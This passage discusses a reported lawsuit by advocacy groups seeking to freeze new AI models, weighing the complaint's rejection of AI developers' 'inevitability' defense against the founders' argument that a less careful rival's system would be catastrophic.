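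*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the complaint's objection to the inevitability claim, which is that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable". A carmaker that sells a car with faulty brakes can't usually defend itself by showing that a competitor would have sold a worse one. The founders have always answered that AI is different because a less careful developer's system would kill everyone, including the careful developer's customers. To use that argument in court, they would need evidence of what their rivals would have done without them.
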